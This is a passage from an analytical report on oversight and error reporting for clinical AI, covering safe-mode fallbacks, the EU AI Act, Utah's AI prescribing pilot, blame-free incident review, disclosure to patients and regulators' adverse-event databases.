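A system could also monitor itself and call in a person when it runs into difficulty. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a design with four layers of self-assessment. The first estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The second checks whether the output makes sense in context and whether the system can explain it. The third looks for ethical problems and for signs that the model has been optimizing a poor proxy for the real clinical goal. The fourth escalates the case and keeps a human in command. Roy sets out the architecture and its mathematics but has not yet tested it on clinical cases.

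This would put scarce attention where it is most useful if the system's uncertainty tracks its errors, but the two may not match. The note-drafting tool that missed a patient's penicillin allergy had no basis for signaling uncertainty, because it hadn't detected an allergy to record. For errors like that, a hospital needs checks that don't depend on the model's assessment of its own output, such as comparing a sample of notes with the recordings.

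*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* proposes that no autonomous diagnosis should be final, and that a patient or clinician should always be able to have a professional review it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals would check for this override path when buying a system and reject any system without one, however accurate. The paper presents the rule as a hypothesis for others to test and gives no data on whether it works.

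One of its own examples shows the difficulty. Tuberculosis programmes in Tanzania use software to read chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce, and the software can run in remote places with no trained reader or internet connection. Patients there have no formal way to ask for a human check. Offering that check would mean finding a reader, perhaps in a distant city, and delaying care. The rule also works only when somebody doubts the result. A patient with tuberculosis who hears that her X-ray is clear will probably be relieved and not request a review.

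### When Article 14 reaches medical devices

European Union law will require most AI medical devices to include a way to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the "stop" button and override requirements for high-risk systems. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. This covers the vast majority of them, including most diagnostic imaging and decision support software, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves.

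The duties for these devices were due to start in August 2027, but a package of amendments moved the date to August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules could change again before August 2028, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

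Article 14 also relies heavily on the human overseer it is meant to support, who must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that governance frameworks of this kind do little to address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. Article 14 does not require the system to enter a safe state by itself when its data feed fails, either.

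### Utah's staged review

Utah's prescribing pilots start in safe mode, with the tightest restrictions, and loosen them as evidence accumulates. The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The AI must pass complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes asking for a refill, being denied and going straight to a video call with a doctor.

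Review of Doctronic's prescription refills loosens in the same three phases as for Nolla's acne prescriptions, from approval beforehand to review afterwards to random samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase two, reporting that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases.

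Results from the first five months suggest that a sample might miss most of the inappropriate renewals. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If the other 3% persisted into later phases, neither physician would support about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI approved, and a 10% sample would contain about three of those. Most of the 30 might do no harm, since Doctronic rated its reported disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But these results come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

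The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that this design makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever anyone makes clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight. If the BMJ critics are right, though, continuous review may be less useful than it seems, because a physician who approves hundreds of routine refills may stop reading them. Careful review of one in ten could reveal more about the system, but it wouldn't stop a bad refill among the other nine.

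The pilot also raised the question of who could stop it. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every refill. The board only advises the department, while the state's AI office can modify or cancel the pilot if the pilot misses its safety benchmarks. The department's letter explains how the pilot advances through its phases but gives no error rate that would return it to an earlier one. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

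The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. After seven months Doctronic was still in phase one of a 12-month agreement, so the pilot had produced no evidence about how the AI performs when nobody checks its renewals first. Utah has nonetheless approved more pilots, including one for pelvic floor care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

### When stepping down does harm

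Safe mode can hand work back to the clinicians whose lack of time was the reason for building the system. When a ward loses its alerts, staff have to measure and score patients by hand, with no extra staff to help. Clinicians may also be badly prepared to take over, partly because their skills may have faded. Mitchell and colleagues describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only supervise an automated system lose track of the situation and then struggle to take over when it fails.

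A late handover is the worst case. If the software manages a patient for six hours and shuts down as his blood pressure collapses, the nurse has to take over an emergency she hasn't been following. Designers can set the handover to trigger earlier and include a short summary of what the system has recorded and done. Hospitals can keep extra staff on call for a shutdown, though this costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

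Triggering a safe state earlier produces more false alarms. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations "overly cautious", and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save patients some unnecessary calls with a doctor, but it might also let through some renewals that a physician should have seen. Small hospitals also face more false alarms from chance. If the hospital in the worked example had 100 patients a week instead of 1,000, it would expect only four true alerts, and chance alone would push it past the four-to-one limit in roughly one week in five. Averaging over several weeks would reduce these false alarms, but the hospital would take longer to notice a real fault.

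Patients can also be worse off without the tool. Suppose nurses in the example would spot 30 of the 50 deteriorating patients in time without any software. The alerts catch 40, so in each normal week spent in safe mode, staff would find at least ten more patients too late. A hospital that sets its limit by counting only false alarms ignores those patients. It should estimate how many patients the fallback would miss before deciding how readily to switch to it.

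For Michigan's sepsis alerts the loss may have been small, because, as Wong and colleagues note, no one had shown as of 2021 that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. Nobody yet knows how large the loss would be in Utah. Doctronic argues that trouble getting refills contributes to many preventable deaths, but the state doesn't have robust evidence that the pilot has helped patients. The loss is clearer in a remote tuberculosis clinic with no radiologist, where staff who switch off faulty software may have nobody to read the X-rays.

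## The case for blame-free review of AI errors inside hospitals

A cluster of staff reports can alert a hospital that an AI tool needs to go into safe mode, but only if staff write the reports. Patient-safety specialists expect many people to stay silent if admitting a mistake could bring punishment. They also think a hospital learns little from the reports it does receive if it starts by looking for someone to blame. In their view, the hospital should first use a report to find out how the error arose, so that it can change the conditions that made the error likely.

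The London Protocol, a method for investigating clinical incidents used by hospitals in several countries, takes this approach. Vincent, Adams and colleagues revised it in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (2024) to cover longer periods of care, more care outside hospitals and newer technology, including AI. They want hospitals to keep investigations separate from any disciplinary process and never to start with discipline, though they accept it is sometimes appropriate. Most safety problems have wider causes, such as workload or badly designed equipment, and blaming one person leaves those causes in place.

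The case for blame-free review also rests on candour. De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Blame to Learning* that staff who expect to be punished for openness will withhold the most useful information. In the example of the woman with a penicillin allergy, only the family doctor knows whether anyone read the drafted note before signing it. If a truthful answer could lead to a disciplinary warning, the doctor may well say that the note looked fine, and the clinic will go on believing that its check works.

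The US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its ten main safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. According to TechTarget, ECRI attributes underreporting to overly complex reporting systems and to fear. These are expert judgments, and staff surveys test the claim about fear more directly. *Beyond the report*, a study of one maternity service, likewise concludes that the design of the reporting system and the reporter's assessment of personal risk both affect what goes into an incident report. Removing blame would therefore address only one of the reasons for underreporting.

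### Why ordinary incident forms miss AI errors

A clinician can't report an AI error without knowing that AI was involved. Suppose a note-drafting tool at one clinic leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's record. An emergency doctor elsewhere who asks about allergies and avoids the drug may report that the record was wrong, but nothing in front of her shows that an AI tool caused the omission. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke Health's work on evaluating and governing AI, told a meeting in 2026 that health systems have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to an event. She added that an AI system can repeat the same error across many patients before anyone sees a pattern (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026).

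Even when staff suspect the AI, the usual form leaves out much of what an investigator needs. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that traditional reporting has no structure for preserving the model's input, output or version. A report that the AI "suggested the wrong antibiotic" is hard to investigate a month later, because the vendor may have updated the model and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

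There are also too many errors to report one by one. Raj Ratwani directs a centre at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, that studies how people work with medical technology. When his organisation tests note-drafting tools, it finds several errors in each patient encounter. Doctors will not file an incident report for every omission, so a hospital will hear about only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the errors.

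MedStar lets staff flag possible AI involvement in its incident reporting system, and Duke is introducing a similar flag. Duke has also opened an inbox for AI problems that don't affect safety, and includes clinicians who understand AI in some reviews. Ratwani, of MedStar, calls its flag "a weak solution" because staff may attribute an AI problem to something else. MedStar is therefore working towards regular tests of its AI tools, which would find some errors without relying on staff to notice them.

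### AI morbidity and mortality review

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they examine a death or complication and decide what to change. Mui and colleagues propose a similar review for AI errors and near misses. It would cover any AI that clinicians use in patient care, including consumer chatbots the hospital never approved, but not chatbots that patients consult on their own.

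The review has five steps:

1. **Detection.** A staff report, chart review, audit or monitoring system brings the event to light.
2. **Intake.** The clinician records the basic facts on a standard form.
3. **Preservation.** The hospital saves the input, the output, the version, the way the output appeared on screen and any logs.
4. **Review.** A group with clinical, technical, safety and operational expertise reconstructs the event and classifies it.
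5. **Correction.** The group assigns each change to a named owner with a deadline, and follows it up.

The intake form has twelve fields. The first five are a title, how the event came to light, where it happened, which tool was involved and the user's role. The clinician then describes the patient's situation and copies in the AI's input and output. In the last four fields, the clinician states what a safe output would have been, what was wrong with the actual one, what harm it did or could have done, and which published evidence supports the complaint.

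This is a lot to ask of a nurse at the end of a shift, especially finding the published evidence. ECRI believes that complicated systems discourage reporting. If so, the form could reduce the number of reports. A hospital could have the software copy the input, output and version into the form, and leave the literature search to the safety team.

Mui and colleagues leave the technical investigation to specialists, who have ten further fields to complete. These include the tool's approved use and its actual use, the settings in force at the time, the quality of the source data, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. The review goes ahead even if some of this information is missing, because otherwise the tools with the worst-kept records would be the hardest to review. If the hospital has no log, for example, the reviewers record the gap and may treat it as a weakness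 that needs its own correction.

The group then classifies the event in four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI, or the work around it, created the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the change the group assigns. Mui and colleagues want reviewers to trace the error through all four parts rather than choose between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. They call the process "blame-free but not accountability-free", meaning that somebody must still fix the problem.

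Whether a review leads to changes in the AI tool depends on the review group's authority. A group that can only recommend changes may produce good case summaries while the tool stays as it was. The proposal therefore calls for a review body that is independent of the people who develop the AI or manage the vendors, can assign corrections, and has a set threshold for taking a case to the hospital's leaders, the vendor or a regulator.

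### A warfarin case from report to correction

In one of the paper's illustrative cases, a 72-year-old patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because of an irregular heartbeat. The patient has painful, frequent urination, and a urine test points to an infection. The primary care doctor plans to start an antibiotic and consults an AI model, which recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day for five days and adds that no further medication review is necessary. This antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and could cause serious bleeding.

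The intake form includes the doctor's prompt, which stated that the patient was taking warfarin, so missing information can't explain the error. The form's "safe output" entry describes a response that recognises the interaction, suggests another antibiotic such as nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin where appropriate, and prompts the doctor to review the patient's warfarin treatment and blood-clotting tests.

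The reviewers classify the trigger as the choice of an antibiotic for an older adult on warfarin, the mechanism as a failure to recognise a drug interaction, and the clinical pathway as an inappropriate recommendation that raises the risk of bleeding. They propose four corrections: a fixed software rule that checks for antibiotics that interact with warfarin, suggested alternatives to dangerous combinations, a reminder to monitor clotting, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk prescriptions. The fixed rule looks the most dependable because it works even when the language model misses the interaction and the doctor is in a hurry.

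The case also shows some gaps in the method. The stated mechanism mostly repeats the error and doesn't explain why the model ignored a drug named in the prompt. An investigator could run the same prompt many times to see how often the model fails, then try other drugs that interact with warfarin. It is also unclear whether the doctor prescribed the antibiotic. Mui and colleagues want clinicians to report the action they took, but the form has no separate field for it, so a reader can't tell a near miss from an error that reached the patient. The example lists no owner or deadline for any correction.

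### What agreement on 20 classifications can show

The paper tested the method on five illustrative cases. Besides the warfarin case, these were a weekly arthritis drug renewed as a daily one, a child's antibiotic with no weight-based dose, a contraceptive pill for a woman with a previous blood clot, and a patient on long-term steroids who was about to have surgery. Two clinicians, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, independently classified each case on all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications.

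Both raters co-wrote the paper, so they already shared an understanding of the categories. The cases came from prompts to commercial language models, and each contained a recognisable medication error with the full input and output available. A hospital will also have to classify events in which the log is missing, witnesses disagree or the AI may have made no difference. The paper also gives no fixed list of categories and doesn't explain how much two descriptions had to differ to count as a disagreement.

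Five cases are also very few, since two raters who fully agree on only 55% of cases in the long run would have about a one-in-twenty chance of fully agreeing on five in a row. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the classifications were right or that the corrections worked. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively, so there is no evidence that a hospital using it would repeat fewer errors.

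### What a good report contains

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a different list of what an AI incident report should contain. They care more about comparing events across hospitals, while the intake form is mainly for reconstructing one case.

| Information | Mui and colleagues | Sebin and Karaman Sebin |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Clinician names the tool, investigator adds the version | Yes |
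| Input and output | Yes | Yes, with the output's uncertainty |
| What a safe output would have been | Yes | No |
| What the user did next | Wanted, but no separate field | Yes |
| Group of patients affected | No | Yes |
| Earlier or repeated events | Investigator may add them | Yes |
| Number of times staff used the tool | No | Where possible |

The two lists complement each other. Stating the safe output gives the vendor and the reviewers something specific to dispute. Information about the affected group could show that a drafting tool omits more from the notes of patients with strong accents, a pattern that no single case would reveal.

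A count of errors means little without the number of uses. In an invented example, one hospital receives 12 reports of missing allergies from 60,000 drafted notes, and another receives 6 from 10,000. The first hospital has twice as many reports but a third of the rate, 2 per 10,000 notes against 6. Its tool may still be no better, because staff at the second hospital may report more of the errors they see. A blame-free hospital could therefore look more dangerous than a punitive one.

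A hospital can avoid that problem by checking a sample of outputs whether or not anyone has complained. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in which reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, or 7.8%. In 67 of those encounters, the recommendation also appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. Harmful recommendations can thus be fairly common without measurably affecting how patients do overall.

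A doctor's proposal to the American Medical Association (AMA) goes much further than sampling. In *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, Gold asked the association in April 2026 to recommend regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. These meetings would catch cases that nobody reported, but in a hospital whose software scores every inpatient's risk of deterioration, they would have to cover every inpatient.

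### The London Protocol applied to AI

Vincent and colleagues think healthcare reviews too many incidents too superficially, and they want fewer, deeper investigations. Investigators using the London Protocol piece together the patient's care from records, observation and interviews, including with the patient and family. They identify what went wrong and what went well, and examine the safeguards that should have prevented harm. Then they look for contributory factors at eight levels: the patient, the individual clinician, the task, the team, the working environment, technology, the organisation and the wider institutional setting. Earlier versions of the protocol had seven levels, and the eighth was added because of the growth of digital tools and AI.

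Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, suggest using the protocol to reconstruct how the AI, the clinicians and their surroundings interacted. In the penicillin case, investigators would trace the woman's care back from the emergency department to the appointment four months earlier. They might find that the tool missed her remark, the doctor was running late and the clinic had no second check on allergies.

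Two organisations and probably two vendors hold the evidence, and the hospital may have no right to see the clinic's logs. Johnston and colleagues argue that investigators need only enough evidence to explain what happened, not every internal computation. They think clinical AI may require new duties to keep logs and give investigators access to them, but doesn't require a separate response to harm. Mui and colleagues also want to build on existing safety committees, so the two proposals are more similar than their names suggest.

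Vincent and colleagues caution against making recommendations from one incident, whereas every AI morbidity and mortality review is supposed to end in a corrective action. For the warfarin error, acting on one case is reasonable, because doctors already know about the interaction and a software check is cheap. But if a hospital added a warning after every unusual error, staff would soon face more alerts than they could take seriously.

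The protocol has had some use in practice, though not with AI. De Micco and colleagues describe how investigators in Tuscany traced a cluster of prescribing errors to badly designed electronic prescribing systems and poor communication at handovers. The health service redesigned the software and standardised the handovers, and De Micco and colleagues report measurable improvements in safety. If the investigators had looked only at the doctors and nurses who made the errors, the software would not have been redesigned.

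### Sharing reports between hospitals

A clinic that discovers an AI tool has omitted an allergy can't tell whether the tool is omitting allergies elsewhere. Since 1972, ECRI has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices and other health technology. On August 26, Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that the network now covers AI. Clinicians and health organisations can submit suspected errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each submission and tell the submitter what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

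When ECRI announced the change, it didn't say how many AI reports it had received. It did publish a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common such errors are nationally, but it is notable that so many people in these roles didn't know whether they had seen one.

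The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups, also favour confidential sharing. They issued joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). It advises hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without identifying the hospital or the patient. Under the guidance, hospitals should use existing channels where they can, and the FDA's channels if the AI is a regulated device. Reportable events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update.

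One stated reason for voluntary reporting is to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. This argument is separate from the one about candour, and supporters of public databases and legal duties to report reject it. Blinding also prevents other hospitals from asking the one that reported for more details. A blinded report can still name the product and version, which other hospitals need in order to tell whether they are using the same tool.

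The same guidance mentioned a planned CHAI registry as an example of voluntary reporting, but gave no figures on reports. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a voluntary certification for hospitals' use of AI, which the Joint Commission launched in 2026. The certification's five named areas don't include incident reporting, which was one of the guidance's seven elements, though the area on monitoring may cover it.

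Vendors' contracts can also hinder error reporting. Existing AMA policy, which Gold reproduces, opposes payment for AI systems whose contracts prohibit people from disclosing flaws or harm to patients. A hospital bound by such a clause might struggle to warn others, even if it didn't blame its own staff.

### What the patient is told

Confidential review may help the hospital learn while the injured patient finds out nothing. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where fear of large jury awards has led many hospitals to "deny and defend". UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026) describes administrators who, on legal advice, tell clinicians to stop contact with a patient they may have harmed. Mui and colleagues note that materials from an AI review may qualify for the legal protection that US law gives to patient safety work. That protection encourages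 staff to speak openly but can also keep their account from the patient. None of the framework's five steps is to tell the patient, and neither the intake form nor the investigators' list has a field for whether anyone has.

In the London Protocol, Vincent and colleagues put support for the patient, family and staff before the analysis, and say that the people involved need and deserve an explanation. The hospital can tell the patient what happened, including the AI's part in it, and still keep the staff's discussion confidential. AHRQ notes that a broad range of organisations now endorse disclosing errors and that some US states require it. It has developed a toolkit for programmes that combine open communication with efforts to resolve the patient's case, but warns that hospitals find them complex to run and can alienate families by handling disclosure badly.

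A hospital may be unable to explain an AI error even when it wants to. In the UK, a statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and explain the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, test this duty on an invented case. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department unwell and mildly confused. The AI rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, but she had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The staff can tell her about the harm but can't explain why the model discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model weighs the evidence.

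Ibrahim and Hudson argue that a meaningful explanation has three parts: the main facts behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the model is for patients like this one. They would require high-risk systems to make such explanations possible. They concede that an opaque model might save more lives than a transparent one, and that doctors can't always explain their own reasoning. But they reply that people can at least question a doctor afterwards.

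Even without seeing inside the model, the hospital could tell the woman that the software rated her as low risk, that this delayed a senior review, and that her medication probably hid a warning sign. The vendor could also rerun the model with a faster heart rate and report whether the score changed, without revealing the model's design. That would answer the question she is most likely to ask, whether the software missed her illness because of her tablets, though it wouldn't fully explain the model's reasoning.

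Disclosure also matters after a near miss. If the emergency doctor catches the penicillin error, the woman is unharmed, but her family doctor's record still lists no allergy. She needs to know so that she can have it corrected before another doctor relies on it. The same tool may have left allergies out of other patients' notes, and those patients have no reason to suspect a problem. A review that ends with a software fix would protect future patients, but somebody would still have to find the affected notes and contact the patients.

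## The case for compulsory reporting to regulators

ECRI's network can warn a manufacturer about a faulty AI tool, but it can't order a fix, and it receives only the reports people choose to submit. Supporters of compulsory reporting think this is too weak for software that hundreds of hospitals may run in identical copies. They want a legal duty to report serious errors to a regulator with the power to order a correction.

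Suppose an AI program that reads brain scans misses one kind of bleed once in every 2,000 scans. A hospital that runs 200 scans a month will see the error about once in ten months, and its staff will probably put it down to bad luck. If 300 such hospitals use the program, it makes about 30 of these errors a month. Even if staff reported only one in ten, a regulator would receive about three similar reports a month. A voluntary network could pool reports too, but only from hospitals that took part, and the manufacturer could ignore its warnings.

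### Who must report under US law

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current US regulation on reporting problems with medical devices, which dates from 1995. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Most reports are due within 30 days, but the limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. User error counts as a possible cause, so a manufacturer can't leave out an injury just because a nurse misread the screen.

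Hospitals have a narrower duty. Within ten working days, they must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices don't have to report at all, although anyone may do so voluntarily. If a radiologist catches the missed bleed in time, the hospital has no legal duty to report the near miss. If it tells the manufacturer anyway, the manufacturer decides whether its own product had a reportable malfunction.

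A duty to report has little effect when staff don't realise that a device was involved. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list this as one reason device problems go unreported, along with staff not knowing how to report and a general culture of not reporting. They found that regulators had no reporting process specific to AI and relied on their processes for other devices.

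### Two reporting duties in the European Union

Manufacturers in the European Union already have to report serious incidents with medical devices to a national authority. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, they have 15 days to report most incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The regulation also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, which include some near misses.

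Article 73 of the AI Act adds a second duty. Providers of high-risk AI, usually its developers, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type (Jones Walker). The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement of draft guidance lists early risk detection and quick action among the aims. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider "immediately", meaning within 24 hours under the draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hamper an investigation, so a provider that wants to fix a dangerous fault at once has good reason to report it quickly.

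The AI Act's reporting duty is much narrower for medical devices. The Act's text (Springlex, 2024) limits these reports to a single category of serious incident, which Taylor Wessing identifies as infringements of fundamental rights. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses a tumour in a woman, who later dies of a cancer that doctors could have treated. The manufacturer would report her death under the device rules. If someone then found that the program missed twice as many tumours in women as in men, that might be unlawful discrimination, which the manufacturer would have to report under the AI Act.

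This division spares manufacturers from reporting the same injury twice. But each member state chooses which authority receives the AI Act reports, and if that authority isn't the device regulator, neither of them might see the whole problem. Nobody can detect this kind of discrimination from one patient's case, so someone has to compare results for women and men before it can be reported.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
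|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
| US device rules | Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, including some near misses | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for the gravest |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Provider | Infringements of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

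It is not entirely clear when Article 73 will start to affect medical devices. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists August 2, 2026. As Cuatrecasas explains, the amendments of July 2026 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament summarises the change as postponing the obligations on high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Makers of medical AI will therefore most likely not have to report anything under Article 73 before then, though the device rules continue to apply.

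Some hospital software could come under the AI Act sooner. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients. If a triage system is not a medical device, its provider will have to report deaths and serious harm to health under the Act, not only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Clinical AI that is not a device

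Much of the AI that clinicians use falls outside these device rules. Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and note-drafting tools. When a doctor asks a general chatbot about a drug dose, the chatbot's developer usually has no duty to report errors to the FDA.

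If the drafting tool that left out the woman's penicillin allergy isn't a device, its developer doesn't have to tell the FDA about the omission. The emergency department's program may be a device, but a report about it could easily miss the cause. The family doctor could complain to the drafting tool's developer, but US device law wouldn't require the developer to pass the complaint on or to warn other clinics.

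Hospitals want to keep part of this gap. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked the agency to confirm that new monitoring standards would not apply to decision support tools that fall outside the definition of a device. The association argued that such tools often address a particular problem for a short time, perhaps six months, and that extra requirements would delay them. The argument is fair for a small tool that addresses a temporary problem, but much less persuasive for a commercial product that runs in hundreds of hospitals for years.

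A legislature could instead apply the reporting duty to any AI that informs a patient's care, whether or not it is a medical device. It would then have to set a high threshold for reporting, because no regulator could investigate every error in a drafted note. A duty to report only serious harm, and near misses that could have caused it, would be more manageable, though somebody would still have to recognise that the AI was involved.

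### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked it to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 (63%) of the reports. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples, and the other is a home blood glucose meter used with a smartphone app. Neither is much like a sepsis alert or a program that drafts notes, so the database offers little evidence about the tools that worry most hospital staff.

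The reports were also incomplete. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% (about 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% did not identify the reporter's occupation (about 13% for devices in general). The location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Only 16% of the reports described harm, and 4% near misses. The share of near misses may be low partly because hospitals are not required to report malfunctions that injured nobody.

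Recalls are a rough test of whether the reports give warning of problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE by device and manufacturer name, and also searched manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

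In their data, 52 devices had at least one matching US report, and manufacturers had recalled 14 of those (27%). Among the 851 devices without a report, the share was 3%. A report therefore seems to be a sign of trouble, although some reports may have come after the recall. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching US report, and 22 of those had no European notice either. Matching by name will have missed some reports, but a regulator who waited for a report before looking at a device would probably still have overlooked many that manufacturers later recalled.

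### Why the reports give no error rate

The number of reports depends on how often people use the device, how often it goes wrong, how often someone notices and how often that person reports it. MAUDE records none of these. The microbe-identifying machine's 319 reports would be alarming if laboratories had run a few thousand tests, but reassuring if they had run tens of millions. Babic and colleagues warn against treating the two most-reported products as the worst, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

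Dividing the number of reports by the number of uses would give only a rate of reports, which still depends on how many errors people notice and report. A regulator could estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing a few hospitals' reports with the errors found in a random sample of their AI systems' outputs.

### Why a report seldom shows what the AI did

Only two of the 943 reports concerned deaths, and both involved users of the glucose meter. In one, the manufacturer later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user's husband said she had had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the meter was at fault. Several malfunction reports about the same product turned out to involve user errors, such as testing with expired strips.

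A 2019 case shows how hard it can be to attribute an injury. A scan-based analysis of blood flow in a hospital patient's heart came back negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked properly. An outsider counting injuries from AI devices would include this one. HeartFlow may well be right about the cause, but the only investigation on record is its own. Babic and colleagues would like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

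Some AI failures can't be detected from a single case. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, it hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because it also gave her a 20% chance of being healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, when only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong about the group, yet each of the 70 healthy patients looks like an unlucky but acceptable result. They also describe doctors who find a triage tool useless and quietly ignore it. Because nobody is hurt or complains, the manufacturer and the FDA never learn that the tool doesn't work.

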